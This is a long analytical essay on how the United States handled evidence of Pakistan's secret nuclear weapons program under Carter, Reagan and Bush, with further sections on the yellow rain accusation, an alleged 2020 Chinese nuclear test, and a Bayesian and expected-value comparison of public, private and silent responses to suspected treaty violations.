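Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in January 1972, a month after the country lost its eastern part, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. A few years later the engineer A. Q. Khan came home from the Netherlands with stolen designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and Pakistan began building a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. President Carter cut off aid in April 1979 after American intelligence discovered the plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*.

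By that June the State Department had decided that its policy had "reached a dead end". Declassified documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that officials no longer expected to reverse the enrichment program. Within a few months they had settled on the narrower aim of stopping Pakistan from testing a device or passing the technology to other countries.

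In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in January 1980 that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being". American aims had already shrunk before the invasion, but the invasion explains why Washington resumed aid on such a large scale. Zia dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as "peanuts" and later accepted a package from President Reagan worth several billion dollars.

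The Reagan administration also thought aid might restrain Pakistan. If Zia wanted the bomb because he feared India, conventional weapons and a close relationship with Washington might make him feel safe enough to do without it, or at least to put off a test. The State Department's intelligence analysts were doubtful. In March 1981 they wrote that "Pakistan will not give up this program". In June they judged that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, but that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough enriched uranium for a test until 1983.

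### What Zia heard in private

In the spring of 1982 American officials found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in nuclear bombs. In July Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia. Walters said the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistan was having weapon components made abroad, and that the administration would have to inform Congress. Zia denied it. The next day he told Walters that the information must be right, but wrote to Reagan that it was a "total fabrication". Walters reported that Zia either did not know what Pakistan's agents were doing or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" Walters had ever met.

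Walters thought that Zia had understood the warning and was only saving face. A private approach is supposed to let a leader back down without embarrassment, but Pakistan kept trying to buy the same sort of equipment. In October Walters went back to warn Zia that American aid was in grave jeopardy. This time he showed him drawings of Chinese-influenced bomb designs that American intelligence had obtained. Showing them put the source at considerable risk, since few people can have had access to them. Zia gave his word of honor that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device.

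The silence was therefore only public. Besides confronting Zia, American diplomats sent confidential demarches to West Germany, Turkey and other countries whose companies were selling Pakistan parts, and officials briefed members of Congress in closed sessions. (Carnegie and Carson count confidential sharing with other governments as publicity, so their coding of Pakistan's program as hidden is open to question.)

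### The limits and what became of them

In November 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. Shultz set out options that ranged from ending aid to issuing another warning, and evidently preferred a warning. When Zia visited the White House on 7 December, Reagan gave him a list of things Pakistan must not do: assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards (the inspections that check for military use), or separate plutonium outside those safeguards. The list did not include uranium enrichment, Pakistan's most promising route to a bomb.

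The administration tried to close this gap in 1984 by asking Zia not to enrich uranium above 5%, a level suitable for power reactors but not for weapons. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes an argument over how to word the warning. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), wanted Reagan to state that higher enrichment could end American aid. Adelman feared that vaguer language would lead Zia to expect continued aid even if he began to stockpile weapons.

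In his letter of 12 September, Reagan told Zia that enrichment above 5% would have "the same significance" as the activities they had discussed in 1982, but he made no explicit threat. Zia promised in his reply to do nothing to embarrass the administration, but did not mention the 5% limit. The following March, the administration notified Congress that it would sell Pakistan 500 Sidewinder missiles.

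| Limit | What Pakistan did | American response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear test | Did not test until May 1998, after India had | Aid had already ended in 1990 |
| No assembled device | Was able to assemble one by 1987 | Presidents certified through 1989 that Pakistan did not possess one |
| No enrichment above 5% | Had passed 90% by 1987, according to American intelligence | Officials complained, and aid continued |
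| No transfer of weapons technology | Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea | American intelligence missed much of the trade |

In June 1986 Adelman told the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for one or more nuclear devices. Adelman argued that because Washington had only talked, Zia believed he could "lie to us with impunity". Adelman wanted to make Zia choose between American aid and high enrichment. But when Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, came to Washington the next month, the State Department's briefing book suggested only hinting that aid might be hard to get through Congress. Junejo publicly reaffirmed the 5% limit.

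The State Department's Michael Armacost raised the matter again with Zia in August 1987, saying Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed this off and said Washington would have to accept his word.

Zia's promise not to embarrass the president seems to have mattered more in practice than his technical promises. He had long since crossed the enrichment limit when, in early 1987, Khan spoke publicly of a nuclear weapons capability and Zia said that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. A senior State Department official then warned that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President".

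### How the aid laws rewarded not knowing

Congress had passed laws meant to make aid depend on Pakistan's conduct. The Symington amendment of 1976 denied aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Carter applied it to Pakistan in 1979. In 1981 Congress let Reagan waive it for Pakistan for five years, but required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

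The Solarz amendment of 1985 barred aid to any country that illegally sought American goods that would contribute significantly to making a nuclear explosive. The president could waive the ban on security grounds.

That year Senator John Glenn and others also wanted the president to certify, as a condition of aid, that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. Reagan could hardly have certified this truthfully. The White House and its supporters instead won a weaker condition, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Perkovich (2006) says in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that the administration encouraged the amendment to keep Congress from imposing serious sanctions.

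The word "possess" could be read narrowly. A country can enrich the uranium, shape the metal and test the trigger, yet keep the parts in separate buildings. American intelligence could show that Pakistan was working on a bomb, but the law now depended on whether anyone had put one together, which satellites could not see. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October with Chinese help. The following July, the State Department's briefing book for Junejo's visit estimated that Kahuta could make enough material for several devices a year, but concluded that Pakistan did not have one. The source and the State Department could both have been right if Pakistan had made the parts of a weapon but not assembled them.

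The law also gave officials a reason to prefer denials. According to the Wilson Center, they feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its program, the president could no longer certify. An admission, normally a useful result of private talks, would have ended the aid.

The size of the penalty was another problem. Representative James Leach argued in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and suggested a milder sanction such as a partial cutoff. Some made-up odds show why this might have worked better. If Zia saw a 10% chance of losing the whole $600 million a year, his expected loss was $60 million, but an 80% chance of losing a quarter of it would have doubled that to $120 million.

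### The smugglers

In the summer of 1984, customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out 50 krytrons, fast electronic switches that can trigger nuclear weapons. Vaid made a plea bargain and was deported. The prosecutors had not understood the importance of documents linking him to an official of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission.

When the reporter Seymour Hersh suggested that the State Department had played down the case, its lawyers denied it. Burr found that they had drafted a request for vigorous prosecution, though it is unclear whether the Justice Department received it. Arch Turrentine, an ACDA official, thought some people at the State Department might have been reluctant to press the case for fear of harming relations with Pakistan. He also thought the outcome had given Pakistan the impression that Washington was fairly relaxed about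 its weapons program. The evidence suggests confusion as well as reluctance. Congress responded to the case with the Solarz amendment.

That amendment was first tested in July 1987, when Arshad Pervez was arrested for trying to buy beryllium, which can help start a nuclear chain reaction in a bomb, and a very strong steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents another dispute between Adelman and the State Department. Adelman thought the facts already justified invoking the amendment. The State Department wanted to wait for more evidence, and warned Congress that a hasty reaction could weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union about leaving Afghanistan.

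In November Adelman proposed a compromise. Reagan would invoke the amendment at once, wait until January to decide whether to waive it, and delay the yearly certification. The uncertainty would pressure Pakistan without ending the relationship. Instead, on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

Twelve days later the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the buying network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. (Pervez later won a retrial, pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and went free in 1990.)

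Inam ul-Haq, a retired brigadier who had been working with Pervez, escaped arrest by leaving the United States at the last minute. Some journalists allege that State Department officials warned Pakistan of the planned arrest. Armacost did tell Zia that the department had alerted his government to an issue that needed urgent attention. But Armacost may have meant only the illegal buying, so his remark does not prove that anyone disclosed the arrest plan.

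### What Congress heard

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who followed Pakistan's nuclear purchases, gave the best-known account of officials misleading Congress. After the Pervez arrest, Representative Stephen Solarz, who wrote the amendment, called for a secret briefing. General David Einsel, a senior intelligence official, told the subcommittee that the evidence of a Pakistani bomb effort was inconclusive, according to Newsweek Pakistan. Barlow then contradicted him. By his own account, as summarized in Dawn, Barlow told the members that there had been "scores" of illegal transactions and that the buyers were agents of the Pakistani government.

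Barlow moved to the Pentagon in 1989, when it was planning to sell Pakistan more F-16s for $1.4 billion. He wrote an analysis concluding that Pakistan could use the F-16s it already had to deliver nuclear bombs, and that the new sale would be illegal. BASIC's *What, me worry?* reports that someone rewrote the analysis to endorse the sale. Arthur Hughes, a Pentagon official, then testified that delivering nuclear bombs with the F-16s was far beyond Pakistan's ability. Barlow complained that Congress had been misled, and he lost his job within days.

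Much of this story comes from Barlow, who had a grievance. But the intelligence bureau's December 1987 memorandum supports the substance of what he told Solarz's subcommittee. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) also concludes that other evidence eventually corroborated his charges about Pakistani smuggling and official efforts to conceal it. His claim that State Department officials tipped off smugglers is less well supported.

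Members of Congress who followed Pakistan's program closely knew roughly what was happening. Glenn told Pakistani officials in November 1984 that they seemed to be copying Israel by developing weapons without testing them, and Solarz told Zia in 1986 that he believed Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium. But these members lacked an official admission that would have forced their colleagues to vote on the issue. In late 1987 Congress let the Symington waiver lapse, which stopped new aid commitments for a time, and then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted.

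### The cutoff of 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan again that year, though some officials later acknowledged knowing at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the limits. In 1990 Bush could not certify it. Aid stopped, and 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered had still not been delivered five years later, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

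Perkovich and many Pakistanis connect the change to the Soviet withdrawal. A book review in South Asian Voices puts more weight on a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, during which Pakistan took nuclear precautions that broke its private promises about enrichment and bomb cores. These explanations are compatible, because the crisis apparently gave Washington stronger evidence, and the Soviet withdrawal had removed its main reason for giving Pakistan the benefit of the doubt.

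### What did silence gain?

American aid to the Afghan resistance kept flowing through Pakistan until the Soviet Union withdrew, but it is less certain that a tougher nuclear policy would have interrupted it. The CIA predicted in September 1985 that if Washington cut off aid, Zia would reduce his support for the resistance and work harder on the bomb, and might fall from power. British and Australian diplomats suggested in 1986 that Pakistan would respond to a cutoff by seeking an accommodation over Afghanistan. But the CIA also noted that Zia had his own reasons to want the resistance supplied, because he feared a Soviet army settled on his border. These predictions were about a complete cutoff, and nobody seems to have made a similar case against delaying a shipment of aircraft.

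Pakistan also refrained from testing a nuclear weapon until 1998. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that this fit a pattern in which the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to keep them from testing it or taking further steps. On this view, quiet bargains like the one with Israel in 1969 were still part of nonproliferation policy. An open test could have led neighbors to build their own weapons and made the rule against new arsenals look empty. Bell (2023) similarly counts the deals that kept these three arsenals opaque among the successes of American policy.

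Several historians and political scientists responded to Rabinowitz and Miller's article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Leopoldo Nuti thought the article exaggerated the continuity of American policy, and that Rabinowitz's earlier book gave a better account of how presidents traded nonproliferation against Cold War aims. He wrote that the Cold War came first when the two conflicted. Julia Macdonald suspected that Washington would have pressed all three countries harder if they had been less useful. Hal Brands credited the policy with limiting the damage in some cases, but doubted that American opposition to Pakistan's program had been as constant as Rabinowitz and Miller claim, and cited Brown's remark about setting the issue aside.

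The documents support Rabinowitz and Miller on one point, since they show that American officials never stopped asking Pakistan for restraint. The critics are more convincing about priorities, because Reagan repeatedly chose not to withhold things Pakistan wanted.

It is also hard to say how much the bargain contributed to Pakistan's restraint. The threat to end aid after a test was the most believable American threat, because a test would have been too public for any president to overlook. If Washington had published its evidence and ended aid in 1982, it would have had less left to threaten. But Pakistan may not have wanted to test anyway. Foreign Minister Agha Shahi told American officials in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in having it. By 1985 American energy experts apparently believed Pakistan could have high confidence in its design without a nuclear explosion. After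 the aid ended, Pakistan went eight more years without testing, and tested only when India did.

The claim that silence delayed an Indian reaction is weaker, because India already knew a good deal about the program. Its prime minister wrote to Zia about it in 1979, and in 1984 the CIA thought India might soon strike Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Silence may have reduced the public pressure on Indian leaders to act, but American analysts thought those leaders had good reasons for caution anyway, including the danger of war and the difficulty of destroying well-defended sites. A Pakistani test would have been more provocative than an American disclosure, because analysts expected India to respond with its own tests. Any delay in India's reaction therefore probably owed more to Pakistan's restraint than to American silence.

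### Could pressure have stopped the bomb?

Perkovich thinks Pakistan's army was so determined to match India that no American guarantee or bribe would have changed its mind. The only option left was to physically deny Pakistan the technology. That would have required help from China, which instead gave Pakistan a bomb design. Khan had also brought home much of what Pakistan needed before export controls could stop him.

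The pressure the United States did apply had mixed results. In the late 1970s it helped persuade France not to supply Pakistan with a plant for separating plutonium, but Pakistan was already turning to uranium. The aid cutoffs of 1979, under Carter, and 1990 did not stop the enrichment program. Neither cutoff is a good test of what Adelman proposed. In 1979 Pakistan was receiving little American aid, so it had little to lose. By 1990 it could already build a bomb, and giving up that ability would have been much harder than leaving the last steps undone.

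The best opportunity was probably between 1982 and 1986, when Pakistan wanted the aid and the F-16s and had not yet produced much weapons-grade uranium. Officials suggested several measures short of a complete break, such as delaying the Sidewinder sale in 1984. In December 1987, when it was probably too late to prevent a bomb, ACDA's acting director, Norman Wulf, proposed withholding radar aircraft until Pakistan cut its enrichment, and somebody wrote "NO" beside the proposal.

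Officials also believed that withholding aid would reduce American influence in Pakistan, which was a reason not to use it as leverage at any time. In 1982 the CIA warned that Pakistan would probably share an advanced F-16 radar receiver with China. Shultz and some intelligence officials favored supplying it anyway, partly because they thought that by refusing, Washington would lose the influence that got Walters in to see Zia.

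Even so, American pressure in the early 1980s probably would not have ended the program, though it might have slowed enrichment or kept it at a lower level for a while. South Korea gave up its weapons program in 1976 under threats to its alliance with the United States, but it had American troops to protect it. Pakistan had lost a war to India, and Bangladesh with it, while nominally an American ally.

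### What did silence cost?

The damage to American credibility is well documented, at least inside the two governments. Zia broke one promise after another, and senior American officials told each other so in writing. Each time the aid continued, he had more reason to ignore the next warning. Iklé had predicted this for a state that expects to withstand the reaction to its cheating.

The sudden cutoff of American aid in 1990 also did damage, because Pakistanis saw that Washington had tolerated the program when it needed them and punished it when it did not. Perkovich argues that this destroyed what respect they had for nonproliferation rules. If so, the inconsistency caused the harm, and a modest penalty in 1984 might have upheld the rules better than a severe one in 1990.

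Pakistan completed its weapon while receiving American aid. A senior Pakistani official admitted in 1992 that the country had been able to assemble one by 1987, according to Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence*. Perkovich thinks this capability emboldened Pakistan to back an insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir from 1989 and to seize territory near Kargil in 1999. But American silence contributed to any of this only to the extent that speaking out, or withholding aid, would have stopped or slowed the program.

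The same uncertainty applies to Khan's exports. His network supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and investigators in Libya found plans for an atomic bomb. He could not have sold the technology if Pakistan had not built it. The lenient handling of smugglers may also have helped the network, since it had learned to evade export controls for Pakistan and could use the same suppliers and methods for other customers. But much of the trade took place after the United States had ended its aid and lost most of its influence in Pakistan, so the exports are also an argument against how the silence ended.

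As early as November 1982, Shultz warned Reagan in a memorandum that Pakistan might share its nuclear technology with "unstable Arab countries", and two weeks later Reagan told Zia not to transfer it. This limit was hard to enforce because Washington first had to learn of a transfer, and by the 1990s it had few close contacts left in Pakistan who might have reported one.

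## How can the three choices be compared when the evidence is uncertain?

By late 1982 American officials had little doubt that Pakistan was seeking a bomb. Governments are usually less sure about a suspected violation. Whether they should accuse publicly, complain privately or stay silent depends partly on how likely they are to be right.

### From evidence to probability

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, describes how much new evidence should change an estimate. The odds of a breach after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if there were a breach than if there were none.

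Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a state is building a forbidden missile, or odds of 1 to 9. A satellite then photographs a new test stand. The analysts would expect to see such a stand in 60% of cases if a state was building the missile and in 3% if it was not, so the photograph is 20 times as likely if there is a breach. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If the analysts then find a purchase order that is 10 times as likely if there is a breach, and the order is independent of the photograph, the odds rise to 200 to 9, or about 96%.

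The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate, called the prior. An analyst who began at 1% would reach only 17% after seeing the photograph, while one who began at 50% would reach 95%. Two officials who seem to disagree about the photograph may therefore disagree about how likely the country was to violate the treaty in the first place.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that instead of the purchase order, the analysts receive a report from an allied intelligence service that also concludes there is a missile program. If the ally relied on the same photograph, and the test stand is really for a weather rocket, the ally has probably made the same mistake. The estimate should therefore stay near 69%. Analysts who treat the report as independent evidence will wrongly raise it to 96%.

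Analysts can easily mistake one source for two because intelligence services hide their sources from one another. Two agencies may report the same defector's story without knowing it. Before combining reports, analysts have to trace each one to the person or sensor that produced it.

### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages, after which people fell ill and some died. On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of poisoning in Southeast Asia. American officials accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using trichothecenes, poisons that some fungi produce, in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins.

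The physical evidence at the time of Haig's speech was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A university laboratory in Minnesota later reported toxins in several other samples, but the American army's laboratory and Britain's found no toxins in the many samples they tested.

Scientists who examined the yellow spots under microscopes found mostly pollen. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues proposed that the spots were bee feces. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave their nests in large groups and defecate in flight, and a shower of droppings can cover a wide area. The pollen in the samples had lost its protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. Some American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had mixed pollen into the poison, but this did not explain why the pollen was already digested. In 1984 such a shower fell on Meselson's group in Thailand.

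The spots had seemed to be strong evidence of an attack, but if bees leave them everywhere, they are about as likely without an attack as with one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The other evidence had shared sources of error. Most of the positive toxin results came from one laboratory, so a single error there could have affected several of them. Many refugees had talked to one another before their interviews, so 20 matching accounts were not 20 independent observations.

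Most outside scientists who have examined the toxin charge reject it, but the American government has not withdrawn it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalyzed declassified evidence in 2007 and thought it strongly supported the conclusion that some chemical or biological weapon had been used, though they could not reach a definite judgment. Such a weapon may have been used even if Meselson was right that the spots were bee feces, because bee feces do not explain every reported death. But the United States had accused the Soviet Union of using particular toxins, and the evidence for that is poor.

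The Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons program at the time, as Pasechnik later revealed after defecting. A government that has made one doubtful accusation may find it harder to persuade people of a true one.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It is not yet in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Both countries have signed it, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that signatories are widely thought to have a duty not to undermine a treaty's purpose before it takes effect.

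On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. A 2019 American compliance report had expressed only "concerns". China called the new charge completely groundless.

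DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026), which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, replied the same day that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. But it said its network could detect tests of about 500 tons or more. A much smaller or well-muffled test would probably have escaped identification, so the reply was only weak evidence that no test had taken place.

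On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details in a talk recorded in Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, at 9:18 Greenwich time. He thought it very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. Newsday reported that he called it a "probable explosion" in a speech the following week.

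On the day of Yeaw's talk, the CTBTO said in a second statement that its network had detected two events, 12 seconds apart, that were far too small for it to judge their cause with confidence from its data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometers apart, although such weak events are hard to locate. Yeaw described a single explosion, which does not explain the second event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, also found a signal at 9:18. The wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns, and the two are especially hard to distinguish when only one good station has recorded the event. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the event might still have been natural. Satellite images did not settle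 the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Yeaw, the CTBTO and NORSAR all reported a signal at the same minute, but they seem to have relied largely on the same station. As a hypothetical example, an observer might start with a 10% chance that there was a nuclear test and judge the signal three times as likely with a test as without one. The signal would then raise the chance to 25%. Counting the three reports as separate evidence would raise it to 75%.

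Even good evidence of an explosion would not prove that it was nuclear. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) says the blast imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion of the kind China is accused of hiding. The experiment may help analysts tell conventional explosions from nuclear ones.

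A case from August 1997 supports caution. American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, because seismic stations had recorded a small event nearby. Further analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the American government concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion.

The size of the alleged Chinese test is also uncertain. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports Yeaw's estimate of 10 tons, though he said at the Hudson Institute that the true yield was impossible to tell. Liang cites a National Academies report finding that decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If 10 tons is the apparent yield, the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons. This matters because, according to the same report, a test of under 100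 tons is useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while a larger one could help improve more advanced designs.

The American government may have better evidence than it has published. When a reporter asked whether intelligence supported the charge, Yeaw would not go beyond the seismic data. Revealing that data did little harm, because the station belongs to an international network and China already knew about it. The data also let foreign scientists check part of the charge, but they can give no weight to evidence they have not seen.

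They also have to consider the accuser's motives. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the energy secretary later said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. China called the accusation a pretext. American officials who want to resume testing would have a reason to make the charge even on weak evidence, so the charge itself adds little to the published data. Yeaw also cited China's refusal to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. This refusal is a reason for some suspicion, but a secretive government might refuse even if it had nothing to hide.

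The accusation could also contribute to more testing of the kind it alleges. In this case, the accuser might be the first state to respond with its own breach. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, argues that new American test explosions would set off a chain reaction of tests by other countries. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave a similar warning in August.

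Publicity has not prevented private talks. Yeaw said in February that China and Russia had received American cables on the subject, though he did not say when. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that the two governments had been quietly discussing the alleged test.

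In October CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had first raised, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Chinese officials denied proposing the visits. Yeaw repeated the charge at a public event in New York on 8 October, in a presentation that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational".

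Better analysis of old seismic recordings may reduce the doubt. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes comparing seismic waves with those of earlier events, which can reveal signals that routine processing misses. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. So far nobody has publicly confirmed or disproved the charge.

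### An example with invented numbers

A government that has estimated the chance of a breach still has to decide what to do about it. One way to compare the choices is to estimate the benefit of each and subtract its expected costs:

value = p·r·V − s − (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − r)·q·D − k

The first term is the benefit of ending the breach, multiplied by the chance that a breach exists and that it ends. The second is the harm from losing intelligence sources. The third is the harm from a false charge, multiplied by the chance that the suspected state is innocent. The fourth is the danger that the breach continues and a third state copies it. The last is the expected harm if someone leaks what the government is keeping secret.

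All the numbers below are invented. They illustrate which estimates the answer depends on, but they are not a basis for deciding what a real government should do.

| Quantity | Public charge | Private approach | Silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V, value of ending the breach | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| s, loss of sources | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| f, cost of a false charge | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| q, chance of a reactive violation if the breach continues | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
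| D, cost of a reactive violation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| k, expected cost of a leak | 0 | 4 | 8 |

That leaves p, the chance that there is a breach, and r, the chance that it ends. Even if the suspecting state stays silent, r is slightly above zero, because violators sometimes abandon projects for their own reasons.

| Situation | p | r (public / private / silence) | Value of a public charge | Value of a private approach | Value of silence |
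| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain evidence | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.05 | −15.1 | **9.5** | −4.5 |
| Strong evidence and effective publicity | 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.35 / 0.05 | **41.7** | 20.8 | −3.3 |
| Nothing is likely to work | 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | −45.5 | −11.5 | **−4.5** |

When the evidence is uncertain, the private approach is best even though it is slightly less likely to end the breach. The public charge has an expected benefit of 28, but the government loses 15 in sources, 18 from the risk of accusing an innocent state and about 10 from the risk of a reactive violation. The private approach has an expected benefit of 24.5, and its losses total only 15.

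The 9M729 dispute in 2013 was roughly like this. The United States had serious evidence but could not easily show how far the missile could fly, so it had reason to begin in private. That approach failed, but this does not prove it was a mistake, because with these numbers private talks fail to end a real breach about two times in three.

In the second situation the evidence is stronger and publicity is more likely to work, and the higher chance of success matters more. If p rose to 0.95 but a public charge still had only a 40% chance of success, it would be worth 6.3, far less than the private approach. If p stayed at 0.70 and the chance of success rose to 70%, the public charge would be worth 11.0 and would narrowly beat the private approach. A government's own certainty therefore adds only a little to the case for speaking out unless other people also find the evidence convincing.

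This situation resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar case, except that publicity there put hardly any sources at risk and carried no risk of a reactive violation. If s and q were both zero, the public charge would be worth 63.5.

When nothing is likely to work, silence is best only because it has the smallest downside. The State Department saw Pakistan's nuclear program this way, although it kept up its private warnings. In such a case, silence would be best even if the government were certain of the breach, with a value of −3.0, compared with −7.0 for a private approach and −32.8 for a public charge.

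The result depends almost entirely on the belief that pressure would fail. If the breach were certain, a private approach would need only a 9% chance of success to match silence. Kenneth Adelman, who wanted Zia to choose between enrichment and American aid, could have accepted every number except the chance of success and still disagreed with the State Department. The comparison also leaves out the damage a quarrel with Zia might have done in Afghanistan, which was the main objection for many officials.

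Unlike Carnegie and Carson's game, the formula includes the loss of sources and doubt about guilt, so it favors a private approach or silence more often.

### The value of waiting

A government that is 70% sure can also wait for better evidence. In the first situation, raising the matter privately at once is worth 9.5. Suppose the government could instead wait and learn for certain whether there was a breach. If the suspected state was innocent (a 30% chance), the government would drop the matter, which is worth 0. If there was a breach (a 70% chance), it would raise the matter privately, which would then be worth 23. Waiting would therefore be worth 16.1, or 6.6 more than acting at once.

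Evidence that the government can show to others may be worth much more. If it raised a public charge's chance of success to 70%, the charge would be worth 47.8 where there was a breach, and waiting would be worth 33.5. A government might therefore prefer a commercial photograph, which it can publish, to another secret source, which can only confirm its suspicion, even if the photograph is somewhat less conclusive.

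These figures don't include the risks and harm of delay. Someone may leak the suspicion while the government waits, and the forbidden work continues. If the project advanced so far during the delay that a public charge had only a 50% chance of stopping it, most of the extra benefit would disappear and waiting would again be worth 16.1. American officials had years to act before the Krasnoyarsk radar could begin operating, whereas Pakistan's growing supply of enriched uranium made its program harder to reverse.

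New evidence is also useless if it cannot change the decision. In the third situation, silence is best whether the government is 10% or 100% sure of the breach, so it should not risk a spy to become more certain. It should instead try to find out whether the suspected state's leaders would give up the project under pressure, because the answer could change its decision.

### What the comparison leaves out

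A government can begin in private and publish later, an option the comparison leaves out by treating the three choices as alternatives. If an innocent state could always clear itself in private talks, failed talks would mean the breach was real. Going public after that would be worth 10.6 in the first situation, if it still had a 40% chance of working. The talks would fail about 46% of the time, so the option to publish later would add nearly 5 to the value of starting privately. But innocent states cannot always clear themselves, especially if they would have to show a rival their military secrets. A state that has resisted private pressure may also resist publicity, which would have to succeed more than about 31% of the time to be worth trying.

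False accusations also make a government's later accusations less persuasive. Suppose a government publicly accuses 80% of violators but only 5% of innocent states that come under suspicion. Its accusation is then 16 times as likely when there is a breach as when there is none, and would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of a breach from 10% to 64%. If the government instead accused 20% of the innocent states, the same accusation would raise the estimate to only 31%. The f in the formula should therefore include the loss of credibility in all later disputes.

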